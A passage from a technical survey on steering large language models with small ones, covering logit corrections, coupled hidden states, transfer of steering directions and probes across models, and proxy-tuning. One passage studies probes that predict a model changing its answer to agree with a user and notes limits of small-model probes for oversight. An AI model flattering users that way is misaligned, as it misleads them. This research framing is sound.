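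The dial can also control things other than preferences. *Flexible Realignment* trained the added layer on short solutions to mathematics problems, so that changing $\lambda$ lengthened or shortened the reasoning of a 7B reasoning model. A negative $\lambda$ pushed the model away from short solutions and improved its accuracy on three mathematics tests by nearly 4% on average. Most of the change in length came around $\lambda = 0.5$. Merging the two streams' hidden states in early layers, instead of their logits at the end, often made the model repeat exclamation marks.

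### A correction over the vocabulary

Lee and In (2026), in *PALC*, leave the hidden states alone and change only the logits. Their module reads the large model's final hidden state $h$, squeezes it through a narrow *bottleneck* and produces one correction per token in the vocabulary. Papernotes' *PALC*, a third-party summary of the work, gives the formula and the figures that follow:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{down}}\,h), \qquad m = W_{\text{up}}\,z, \qquad u' = u + \gamma\,m$$

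ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For a 7B model, $W_{\text{down}}$ reduces 4,096 numbers to 256, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands those to 32,000, one for each token. The two matrices have 9.2 million weights, or 0.13% of the large model's. The strength $\gamma$ is adjustable, like $\lambda$. Cohen and colleagues' learned bias vector also adds a number to every logit, but PALC's correction changes with the context.

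Lee and In work on logits because each one belongs to a single token, while hidden states represent many concepts along overlapping directions. Changing a logit has a predictable effect on the next token's probabilities, but not on the rest of the answer, because each new token changes the context for the ones after it.

The loss falls as the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses grows. Unlike DPO, it has no reference model to keep the result near the starting point. Training the module also takes less computation than training an added first layer, because the module acts after the last layer and so doesn't require backpropagation through the large model.

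The experiments used one Llama 7B model and one dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5 compared PALC's answers with those of other methods. In the scores below, a tie counts as half a win, so 50% means the two methods did equally well.

| PALC compared with | PALC's score |
|---|---|
| The unmodified model | 58.2% |
| CAA, a fixed steering direction | 77.2% |
| RE-Control, which optimizes hidden states at every step | 61.7% |
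| ARGS, which scores candidate tokens with a 7B reward model | 55.5% |
| BiPO, a trained steering direction | 49.0% |
| GenARM, which uses a 7B reward model that scores token by token | 44.3% |
| Full DPO | 41.2% |

The reported percentages are all consistent with a test of 300 prompts. If the test was that size, the standard error is about 2.7 points, and the win rate over the unmodified model is three standard errors above 50%, which would be a draw. The improvement is probably real but modest. Lee and In also argue that human preferences depend on surprisingly few dimensions, based partly on a bottleneck of only 16 numbers that still scored 53.7%. That score is within one and a half standard errors of 50%, so it may show no benefit, which weakens their argument.

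The strength setting hardly mattered between $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 3$. The score against the unmodified model was 55.3% at 0.5, 58.2% at 1 and 56.0% at 3, differences small enough to be noise. At $\gamma = 10$ it fell to 38.7%. Widening the bottleneck to 4,096 numbers had a larger effect, cutting the score to 18.3%. Papernotes attributes this to overfitting. The drop also casts doubt on the reason for leaving out the KL penalty, which was that a frozen large model already keeps the correction within bounds.

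### Two models joined at their hidden states

CALM passes information one way, from the small model to the large one. *The Bicameral Model* (Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu, 2026) connects two frozen models in both directions. The *primary* model reads the question and writes the answer. The *auxiliary* model can use a tool, such as a calculator, but never receives the question as text, so it has to infer what to calculate from the primary's hidden states.

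Each transfer replaces the receiver's hidden state $h_r$ with a mixture of that state and a translated version of the sender's state $h_s$:

$$h_r \leftarrow (1-g)\,h_r + g\,f(h_s)$$

The translator $f$ is a small trained network. The gate $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that a second small network computes from the receiver's state. This is close to the calibration model's fusion formula, with $f$ in place of the alignment map and $g$ in place of the fixed weight of 0.1. But $f$ and $g$ are both learned by training on the combined system, and $g$ can change at every token.

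For each token, the primary runs up to a middle layer and sends its state to the auxiliary. The auxiliary runs several more layers and sends a state back, which the primary receives at one of its own layers. If the auxiliary writes a calculation such as 564 × 848, the program inserts the result into the auxiliary's text, and the result reaches the primary only through later transfers. The loss is the sum of the ordinary next-token losses on the primary's answer and on the auxiliary's text, excluding the inserted results.

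In their first experiments, Flamant and colleagues joined two copies of Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct with 16 million trained weights. They trained the system five times and measured its accuracy on plain arithmetic, GSM8K and a harder version of GSM8K with awkward decimal numbers.

| System | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Harder GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 37.7% | 50.0% | 13.4% |
| Coupled pair with calculator | 95.7% | 36.2% | 15.0% |
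| Same pair, calculator removed | 29.2% | 27.1% | 4.6% |
| One model trained to call the calculator in text | 99.98% | 49.0% | 32.4% |

The jump in arithmetic is far too large to be noise, and it depends on the calculator. When Flamant and colleagues trained the same connecting networks without an auxiliary model, the system reached only 48.2%. But the coupling lowered the GSM8K score, and none of the 889 choices of layers they tried matched the primary alone on that test. A gate near zero would have left the primary's answers intact, so training did not make the gate close when the calculator was of little use. The pair had also come to depend on the calculator, since without it the pair did worse than the primary alone on all three tests. A single model with the same number of trained weights, which called the calculator in ordinary text, beat the coupled pair on all three.

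The coupling did better where the models had more to exchange. With two copies of Qwen3 0.6B and a constraint solver, accuracy on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose from 37.5% for the primary model alone to an average of 64.7%. Two models trained to cooperate through text scored 29.3% and 31.6% in two runs. The gain depended on including training puzzles that imitated ZebraLogic's style of clues. A shorter training run without such puzzles reached 81.1% on puzzles from Flamant and colleagues' own generator but only 10.3% on ZebraLogic, compared with 48.3% for a run of the same length that included them.

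The two copies are identical, so their hidden states already use the same coordinates and need no alignment map. Passing states between them unchanged, with only the gates trained, gave 39.0% on arithmetic, compared with a baseline of 36.9% in that set of runs. Adding small trained modules inside the frozen models raised this to 84.2% in the best variant, and the full translator reached 96.5%. The receiving model apparently needs more than matching coordinates to use another model's states, and an alignment map fitted afterwards provides only that match.

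These experiments provide little evidence about whether a small model can steer a much larger one, because the two models were the same size. Flamant and colleagues also tried a 32B primary with a 0.6B auxiliary. The system ran, but they had not tuned it for that size, and it still did worse on word problems. In a test with two 4B models and a Python tool, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 62.5%, compared with 81.6% for one model reasoning alone. The auxiliary's advantage always came from a tool, so the experiments also don't show whether this kind of coupling can transfer knowledge held in a model's weights, as CALM did with its memorized strings.

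### Data, running cost and reuse

The added layer and PALC learn from existing collections of preferred and rejected responses. CALM needs examples that combine the two models' skills, and Bansal and colleagues used about 5% of the specialist's language data and 7% of its code data. The Bicameral Model needs the most preparation, because its training examples must line up two streams of text. For the word problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected the primary's answers and marked where each calculation first became possible and where its result was needed. Reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers and needs no such marks. Applied to a system already trained on the marked data, it raised the score on the harder word problems from 16.1% to 20.8% in the best of several settings.

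These systems differ just as much in the time, computation and memory they need to run. PALC took 8% longer than the large model alone to generate 128 tokens, whereas GenARM took more than three times as long. The added layer roughly doubles the computation per token, because both streams pass through every frozen layer. It also needs more memory for the two streams' intermediate results, but only one copy of the large model's weights. The Bicameral Model took 2.7 times as long per token in an unoptimized test. Almost all of its extra computation came from running the second model, and the connecting networks accounted for about 1.5% of the total.

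All of these parts need retraining for each new large model. PALC's first matrix takes one model's hidden states as input, and its second works with only one vocabulary. An added layer produces vectors that suit the frozen layers above it, and Zhu and colleagues trained a new one for each of their four models. CALM and the Bicameral Model can reuse an existing specialist or auxiliary, but the connection to it must be retrained. A separately trained calibration model needs only a new alignment map.

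The evidence for joint training also comes from fairly small models. The added layer has the broadest support, with gains on general conversation in two model families, but the largest model tested had eight billion weights. PALC's results come from one 7B model, one dataset and one judge, and the Bicameral Model's clearest gains come from models below one billion weights on arithmetic and logic puzzles. This kind of intervention can also target correct answers and well-calibrated confidence instead of preferences, as in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026).

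## Moving a steering direction from a small model to a larger one

Developers have to retrain an added layer or a PALC module for each new large model. A steering direction is much smaller, a single vector that researchers can usually extract without training anything. If a direction from a small model also worked in larger ones, researchers could search for it in the small model, where experiments take less compute, and then use it in the larger ones.

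The small model would run only before deployment, to supply the steering vector and some hidden states for fitting an alignment map. The large model would then run alone, with one extra vector addition at some or all of its tokens.

### How to make a direction and map it

The standard recipe starts with two sets of texts, $P$ with the behaviour and $Q$ without it. The model reads every text, and the researcher records its hidden state $h(x)$ at the last token after a chosen layer. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

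$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q} h(x)$$

The steering direction $v$ is the average hidden state with the behaviour minus the average without it, so whatever the two averages have in common cancels out. If the average is (3, 1, 4) with the behaviour and (1, 1, 5) without it, $v$ is (2, 0, −1). Adding a multiple of $v$ to the hidden states during generation pushes the model towards the behaviour, and subtracting it pushes the model away.

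This vector is in the small model's coordinates. The larger model's hidden states use different coordinates and often have a different width, so the vector needs an alignment map. To fit one, a researcher runs the same text through both models and records pairs of hidden states, $h_S$ from the small model and $h_T$ from the large one, at the same token and about the same relative depth. The researcher then finds a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ that bring $W h_S + b$ close to $h_T$. This map is fitted on hidden states, the kind of vector it will later be applied to, whereas Tian and colleagues fitted their matrix $A$ on input embeddings.

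*Ridge regression* finds the $W$ and $b$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \big\|W h_S^{(i)} + b - h_T^{(i)}\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W\|^2$$

The first term is the error over all the pairs. The second penalizes large entries in $W$, which helps keep the map from fitting noise.

*Procrustes* alignment subtracts each model's average state and then allows only a rotation, possibly with a reflection. If the columns of $H_S$ and $H_T$ hold the centred states, the singular value decomposition $H_T H_S^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$ splits the product into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. The best rotation is $R = UV^\top$, which omits the stretch $\Sigma$.

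A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, while ridge regression shrinks directions along which the small model's states vary little. In the simplest case, ridge regression multiplies a direction of variance $s$ by $s/(s+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 10$, a direction of variance 100 keeps 91% of its length and a direction of variance 1 keeps 9%, so a vector at 45° to both would end up about 6° from the first. Ridge regression usually fits the pairs better than a rotation does, but it can change the steering direction.

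A steering direction needs only the matrix. The offset cancels because a direction is a difference between two states:

$$\big(W(h+v)+b\big) - \big(Wh+b\big) = Wv$$

### The linear representation transferability hypothesis

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such maps to work. It proposes that if two models share a tokenizer and train on the same data, some layer of one is approximately an affine function (a matrix plus an offset, as above) of some layer of the other.

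Their argument starts from the idea that a hidden state is a sum of *features*, directions that stand for concepts, each weighted by how strongly the text activates it. Suppose the training data determine one universal set of features, and each model compresses them into its own smaller space. If $z$ is the shared, uncompressed representation of a text, then

$$h_S = P_S^\top z + b_S, \qquad h_T = P_T^\top z + b_T$$

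One can then estimate $z$ from the small model's state and compress it as the large model does. The matrix $P_T^\top (P_S^\top)^{\dagger}$ combines both steps, where the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which undoes the small model's compression as closely as possible.

Undoing the compression is the weak step, because many different $z$ can produce the same $h_S$. The derivation also assumes that both models activate the same features equally strongly on the same text. That assumption is most doubtful for abilities that the larger model has and the smaller one lacks. The smaller model's width also limits a linear map between the two. Hidden states have 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so a linear map from the first to the second can reach at most a 2,304-dimensional subspace.

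Bello and colleagues tested whether the models share features using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into thousands of features. Each Gemma model had a list of 16,384 feature directions. A linear map from the 9B model's list to the 2B model's list left a total error of about 114, which they call strong evidence that the lists are linearly related. But unrelated numbers could give about the same error. Feature directions in such autoencoders normally have length 1. If these do, the 2B list has a total size of $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$, and fitting it with 3,584 columns of unrelated numbers would leave an error of about $128\sqrt{1-3{,}584/16{,}384} \approx 113$.

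On that assumption, the fit is no better than chance. That would be unsurprising, because the test pairs each feature with the same-numbered feature in the other list, and separately trained autoencoders number their features in unrelated orders. Random matrices gave much larger errors, but that comparison means little unless their entries were equally small.

The steering experiments are better evidence. After fitting maps on ten million tokens of text, Bello and colleagues moved features for capital letters, dogs and French from the 2B model to the 9B model, where they kept their meaning. In one example, a passage about a new religion turned into one about a dog-catcher and fleas. A direction that controls refusals also had much the same effect whether it came from the 2B or the 9B model. That comparison used 15 responses at each steering strength.

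On a set of multiple-choice tasks, they then measured the logit of the answer that shows a behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. On most tasks, the 9B model's values under a mapped direction correlated strongly with its values under its own direction. Some of this correlation would appear even with an unrelated direction, because both sets of values come from the same 9B model, which gives some answers higher logits than others without any steering. Repeating the comparison with a random direction in place of the mapped one would show how much.

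Bello and colleagues' formula for the mapped direction also adds the map's offset, which should cancel, so the result includes a constant vector unrelated to the behaviour. They leave open how much larger the second model can be, for example whether a model with 100 million weights could steer one with 70 billion.

### Shorter reasoning in models of up to 235 billion weights

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) successfully moved a direction across a much larger gap than the one between the Gemma models, from Qwen3-1.7B to models of up to 235 billion weights, to shorten their reasoning. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they often write "Wait" and check a step. Many of these checks don't change the answer.

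The steering direction $N$ comes from a variant of the usual method. Vitenko first trained a *natural language autoencoder*, a pair of models in which one describes a hidden state in words and the other rebuilds the state from the description. The hidden states came from layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers. Vitenko then took one correct solution to a competition problem and used the 35 paragraph breaks in it that came just before an expression of doubt. The description of the state at each break ended with a prediction of the next words. Vitenko replaced that prediction with a fixed text in which the solution continues, and the second model turned both the original and edited descriptions into vectors. $N$ is the average of the 35 differences between these pairs of vectors, each difference scaled to length 1.

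During generation, the program adds the direction at paragraph breaks in the reasoning, after the first 256 tokens:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,N$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the added vector is as long as the hidden state. In Qwen3-1.7B, adding it cut the number of tokens on the GSM8K test by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Random vectors of the same length never shortened the output on the easier GSM8K questions or on another mathematics test. Subtracting the direction at a quarter of this strength had the opposite effect, nearly doubling the number of paragraphs expressing doubt. Asking the model to be concise reduced tokens on GSM8K by 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy, so prompting is a serious alternative to steering.

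Vitenko fitted a ridge map for each larger model on about 46,700 pairs of hidden states, all from layers about 70% of the way up. The mapped direction is $WN$, scaled to length 1. The table shows the results on 400 questions from the MATH benchmark and 128 harder math competition problems. The first row is the small model, which needs no map.

| Model | Strength α | MATH: tokens saved | MATH: accuracy, before and change | Competition: tokens saved | Competition: accuracy, before and change |
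|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.00 | 30.2% | 90.2%, −2.1 | 14.1% | 50.0%, −7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | 97.8%, −0.1 | 11.1% | 72.7%, −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.75 | 30.2% | 99.0%, −0.6 | 11.6% | 76.6%, −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.50 | 35.1% | 99.2%, −0.8 | 22.5% | 83.4%, −5.6 |

The reduction in output length depends on the direction, not just on the map. Random directions sent through the same maps lengthened the output by 6.6% in the 8B model and 7.2% in the 30B model. In the 235B model, they lengthened it by 3.5% on the questions that Vitenko used for tuning.

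The small model's direction beat directions extracted from the larger models themselves. On the 8B model, the mapped direction saved 31.9% of tokens, while an ordinary mean difference between the model's own states just before "Wait" and before ordinary paragraphs saved 26.7%. The advantage came from how Vitenko built the direction, and mapping itself reduced the savings. The same kind of mean difference, taken from the 1.7B model and mapped to the 8B model, saved only 22.0%, about four-fifths of what the 8B model's own saved.

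The savings are similar at every size partly because Vitenko tuned the steering strength for each large model. Vitenko tried several strengths on separate questions, ruled out those that reduced accuracy too much or made the model hit the token limit too often, and kept the one whose savings came closest to the small model's. The 235B model needed twice the strength of the 8B and 30B models, and at a strength of 2 instead of 1.5, it hit the token limit in 39% of its attempts at the competition problems.

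### Losing the checks that matter

The losses on the 400 MATH questions look small because the larger models were already close to 100% accuracy. In the 235B model, a drop of 0.8 points roughly doubled the number of errors. On competition problems, its error rate rose from 16.6% to 22.2%.

Moving the direction is not the main cause of the accuracy loss, because the 1.7B model lost the most accuracy without any map. Other ways of shortening the reasoning, such as banning words like "Wait" or stopping early when the model seemed confident, also had lower average accuracy on these problems. The 1.7B model lost more accuracy on harder problems, probably because they need more of the checks that steering removes. On the five levels of the MATH-500 test, from easiest to hardest, its accuracy changed by 0.0, −0.8, −1.0, −2.0 and −8.2 points. Strong steering can also make a model change languages.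 The 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at the competition problems.

A better method would remove only the useless checks, and the hidden states carry some information about which checks are useless. Vitenko trained a probe on the 1.7B model to predict, at each paragraph break, whether the model was about to start a check that corrects a wrong answer, and it reached an AUROC of 0.84. The *AUROC* is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But turning the steering off wherever the probe predicted a useful check preserved no more accuracy than turning it off equally often at random. It also saved fewer tokens, 20.1% instead of 29.5%.

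Building the direction only from useless checks didn't help either. That direction was almost identical to one built from useful checks, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99. A single fixed vector apparently captures the tendency to check but not whether the check is worthwhile.

Fine-tuning can preserve the shorter style after steering is removed. Vitenko fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the shortest correct solutions it produced while steered, and it then used 33.2% fewer tokens on 1,000 new MATH questions without any added vector. Fine-tuning on its shortest ordinary solutions saved almost no tokens. On a harder set of questions, the model fine-tuned on steered solutions used 28.7% fewer tokens, but the loss of accuracy on hard problems remained, at 1.4 points.

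All these experiments used mathematics problems and one family of models. Vitenko also did not try building the direction from hand-written descriptions, so it is unclear whether the model that describes hidden states was necessary.

### What a shared architecture guarantees

The Qwen3 models share a tokenizer, so every token in one model has an exact match in the others. This matters a great deal, judging by a more demanding experiment that moves entire hidden states. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted affine maps between the final hidden states of different models. One model processes the text, and the other supplies only its output head.

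Among 23 pairs whose first model had at least four billion weights, text quality had a 0.90 correlation with how often the two tokenizers split a text in the same places. The tokenizers agreed on at least 67% of tokens in the successful pairs and at most 24% in the failed ones. When the first model had fewer than four billion weights, the text was poor whatever the tokenizer.

Gorbett and Jana also had the combined systems answer 100 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. The last two columns show the percentage of correct answers.

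| Model that does the processing | Output head from | With its own head | With the other head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | 70 | 68 |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 58 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 58 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | 42 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | 70 | 69 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | 42 | 28 |

Mapping from the stronger model to the weaker one lowered the score by at most 2 points in these pairs, while mapping in the other direction lowered it by 6 to 14. A fourth small model, Gemma 3 270M, fits the pattern less well. Its own score was no better than guessing, so it had little room to fall, and Llama 3 8B's score dropped 9 points when it used Gemma's head. With only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single difference.

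This asymmetry is a problem for replacing a large model's states with a small model's. It matters less for steering, because a steered large model still does its own processing. VERS worked with a source model of only 1.7 billion weights, well below the size at which whole-state mapping failed.

Gorbett and Jana also report that maps between middle layers gave 0% accuracy, and they conclude that models are compatible only in their last one or two layers. But they read the mapped states through the output head, which normally takes final-layer states as input, so a middle-layer state could fail the test even if the map were good. Vitenko's directions worked in layers about 70% of the way up, which suggests that useful similarities between models begin earlier.

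An instruction-tuned model usually starts from a base model's weights, so the two have the same shape and, at first, the same coordinates. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vectors trained on one such model work in the other without a map. The team used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train one vector for each layer of a model, then copied the vectors into the other model. In the table, 1 means the copied vectors improved the receiving model as much as vectors trained on it would have, and 0 means no improvement.

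| Vectors trained in → used in | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → instruction-tuned | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruction-tuned → base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base → mathematics | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Mathematics → base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruction-tuned → mathematics | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Mathematics → instruction-tuned | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

The median is 0.34, so a typical copy kept about a third of the gain, but the range is wide. Vectors transferred well from a base model to its instruction-tuned version and much less well in reverse. Between the mathematics and instruction-tuned versions of the 7B model, they were nearly useless one way and harmful the other. Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the steering directions, but the first row of the table fits this conclusion better than the other rows do.

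These results can't show whether fine-tuning changed the models' coordinates or how the models use them. Fitting a map between siblings would help distinguish the two, because a map can correct a change in coordinates but not a change in how they are used. The vectors may also do something simpler than improve reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained only at the last layer worked mainly by making "To" the first word of the answer. Adding that word to the prompt gave about three-quarters of the vector's benefit.

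Models with similar training can still represent details differently. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compares 16 models by measuring the distances between their hidden states for many sentences. The distances in one model had a correlation of about 0.53 with those in another across all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. The models' representations are therefore largely consistent about which sentences are very different, but much less so about which of several similar sentences are closest. A direction for a broad property, such as writing in French, should be easier to move to a larger model than one that depends on fine distinctions.

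A useful map between the two models is likely to exist if they share a tokenizer and were trained on similar data. Equal width and depth only make it possible to copy a vector without a map. A developer can't infer from either kind of similarity how strong the vector should be or whether the larger model will respond to it in the same way.

### Why reading transfers better than writing

An alignment map can also move a probe, which reads a property from hidden states without changing them. Probes and steering directions are both vectors, but they move by different rules. A probe $w$ gives a state the score $w^\top h$. To use model A's probe in model B, one translates B's state into A's coordinates and then applies the probe:

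$$w^\top (M h_B + b) = (M^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top b$$

Here $M$ maps B's states to A's, so the probe in B is $M^\top w$. Moving a steering direction from A to B instead requires the map from A to B. The two rules give the same vector if the map is a rotation, but not in general.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering under the same conditions. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, which are close in size, so they tested transfer between model families rather than from a small model to a larger one. They moved probes and mean differences for truthfulness and positive sentiment between all the models, for a total of twelve comparisons. They measured each steering direction at a strength that caused the same KL divergence on neutral sentences as the target model's own direction.

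The mapped probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's performance above chance. The mapped steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 comparisons. This tendency is consistent but not decisive. Nine comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, mostly because steering kept between 50% and 80% of the effect. The measure also favors probes, because an AUROC near its maximum of 1 hides small losses. On a scale without a maximum, probes kept 65–79% and kept more than steering in nine comparisons.

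The same study helps to explain the difference, because it found that the best probe is not the best steering direction even within one model. Suppose the means of two groups of hidden states differ by 2 along one axis, where the variance is 4, and by 1 along another, where the variance is 0.25. The best linear probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives (0.5, 4), so it relies mostly on the second axis, where the groups overlap less. The difference between the means is (2, 1), which lies mostly along the first axis. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference.

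A probe can succeed with any direction that separates the groups, so it has more room for error. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found an example in probes that distinguish hard mathematics problems from easy ones. The mapped probe kept about 95% of its above-chance performance, although its cosine similarity with the target model's own probe was only about 0.13, an angle of more than 80°.

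The experiments covered six models from four families, each with 4 to 12 billion weights. Maps that reproduced the other model's hidden states more closely did not transfer probes better. With 600 sentences, ridge regression produced hidden states with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to the other model's actual states, compared with 0.60 for a rotation. But probes transferred by the rotation had a higher average AUROC over four tasks, 0.88 compared with 0.85 for ridge regression. Neural networks and other flexible maps also fitted the states better than the rotation but transferred probes less well, even with 20,000 sentences.

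The shrinking described earlier explains this. In the neutral text, 97% of the variation lay along a quarter of the directions. Ridge regression largely preserved that quarter and shrank the quarter with the least variation about seven times as much. But about 40% of the squared length of the probe for hard problems lay outside the preserved quarter.

It is unclear whether rotations are also better for steering. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* found a small advantage for the more flexible map in steering, and VERS used ridge maps. For probes, choosing better text helped more than using a more flexible map. When Alpman and Altun replaced the neutral sentences with unlabelled examples from the task, the average AUROC rose by about 0.02.

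Reading also has limits when the property belongs to the model rather than to the text. Both models read the same text, so they are likely to represent its content in related ways, but they may respond to it differently. Alpman and Altun tried to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with a user. The AUROC fell from 0.78 for the target model's own mean-difference probe to 0.71 for a mapped one, and from 0.82 to 0.62 for probes trained by logistic regression. On the prompts where they could compare the models directly, nearly all the loss for the mean-difference probe came from differences in the models' behavior, so even a perfect map would have identified the wrong examples.

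Vitenko found the same limit when using the small model's autoencoder to describe the hidden states of larger models. The descriptions mostly reflected the text. They had a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.19 with differences in how likely the small and large models were to express doubt next. An overseer can't rely on a small model's probe to predict what a large model will do next without checking the probe against the large model's behaviour.

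Writing to the large model is harder still, because the model has to compute with the result. Alpman and Altun report that they also tried putting rotated states or weights back into a running model, but these preliminary experiments failed the criteria they had set in advance. They give no figures, and replacing states or weights is a bigger change than adding one vector.

An error in a transferred direction can damage steering while leaving the direction usable as a probe. The error changes a probe's score only to the extent that hidden states vary along the wrong part of the direction. A steering vector, however, adds its whole length to the hidden state. At the cosine similarity of 0.13, the part at right angles to the intended direction has 99% of the vector's length, and the later layers process all of it. Raising the steering strength to compensate also enlarges this part.

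## Shifting next-token probabilities with small models

Unlike steering directions, logits need no alignment map if the models share a tokenizer. A program can therefore add the effect of tuning a small model directly to a large model's logits. The usual method takes a small model in two versions, one before tuning and one after. The large model and both small ones read the same text, and at every step the program computes

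$$u = u_L + \alpha\,(u_{S^+} - u_{S^-})$$

Here $u_L$ holds the large model's logits, $u_{S^+}$ the tuned small model's and $u_{S^-}$ the untuned small model's. The strength $\alpha$ is usually 1. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so after the softmax each token's probability is

$$p(w) \propto p_L(w)\left(\frac{p_{S^+}(w)}{p_{S^-}(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and the large model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The untuned small model gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the tuned one gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The ratios of tuned to untuned probabilities are therefore 0.5, 2 and 1. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.25, 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 1.05. Dividing by that total gives about 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19, so B is now the most likely token. Setting $\alpha = 2$ squares the ratios and raises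 B's probability to about 0.79.

Both small models give C twice the probability that the large model does, but this has no effect because only the difference between the two small models is used. By contrast, a calibration model fused into the last layer averages in all of the small model's predictions, including the errors caused by its size.

The sum also equals $u_{S^+} + (u_L - u_{S^-})$, which is the tuned small model plus what the large model learned from its greater size. The combination should therefore be compared with both the untuned large model and the tuned small one. If it improves only on the untuned large model, a developer might as well run the tuned small model alone.

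### Why the log-ratio can serve as a reward

The *log-ratio* is $\log(p_{S^+}/p_{S^-})$. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) justifies adding it to a large model's log-probabilities by treating it as a reward.

The dial on Zhu and colleagues' added layer relied on the known solution to training with a reward $r$ and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. To derive it, write out the objective for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

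$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Define a candidate solution $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. Solving this definition for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

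The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. Taking logarithms of the definition then gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

So the log-ratio equals the reward divided by $\beta$, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant doesn't affect which response to that prompt scores higher.

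Conversely, any tuned model is the exact solution for the reward $\beta\log(\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, even if its developers trained it on examples and never used a reward. If we take this reward from the small pair and apply it to the large model, the best KL-penalized solution is the large model's probabilities multiplied by the small models' ratio, which is the formula above with $\alpha = 1$.

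As with the dial, the result is exact only for whole responses, not token by token. For each token, the exact solution would also account for how tuning changed the small model's probabilities for the text the large model is likely to write afterward. Suppose the large model is equally likely to start with A or B, and tuning the small model changed neither probability. After A, the large model has a 90% chance of writing a word that tuning made half as likely and a 10% chance of writing one that tuning made 1.5 times as likely. After B, tuning changed nothing. The average ratio of tuned to untuned probability is 0.6 after A and 1 after B, so the exact solution starts with A only 37.5% of the time, while the token-by-token version still starts with A half the time.

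A larger gap is that the argument shows how to apply the small pair's reward to the large model but assumes that the reward suits the large model, which may not be true.

### From auxiliary tuning to proxy-tuning

Auxiliary Tuning, which Zeldes and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses one small model and involves no subtraction. The small model is trained while connected to the frozen large one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a token, given that the text should have some attribute, is proportional to the token's ordinary probability times the probability that the text has the attribute once that token is added. The large model supplies the first factor, so the small one needs to learn only the second, which is usually much easier than learning to write. In their experiment, the attribute was the presence of a keyword. Given "My salary is really low" and the keyword "nevertheless", the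 system continued with a sentence that used the word. It included the keyword about as often as a model trained from scratch for the task, and it became fluent after less training.

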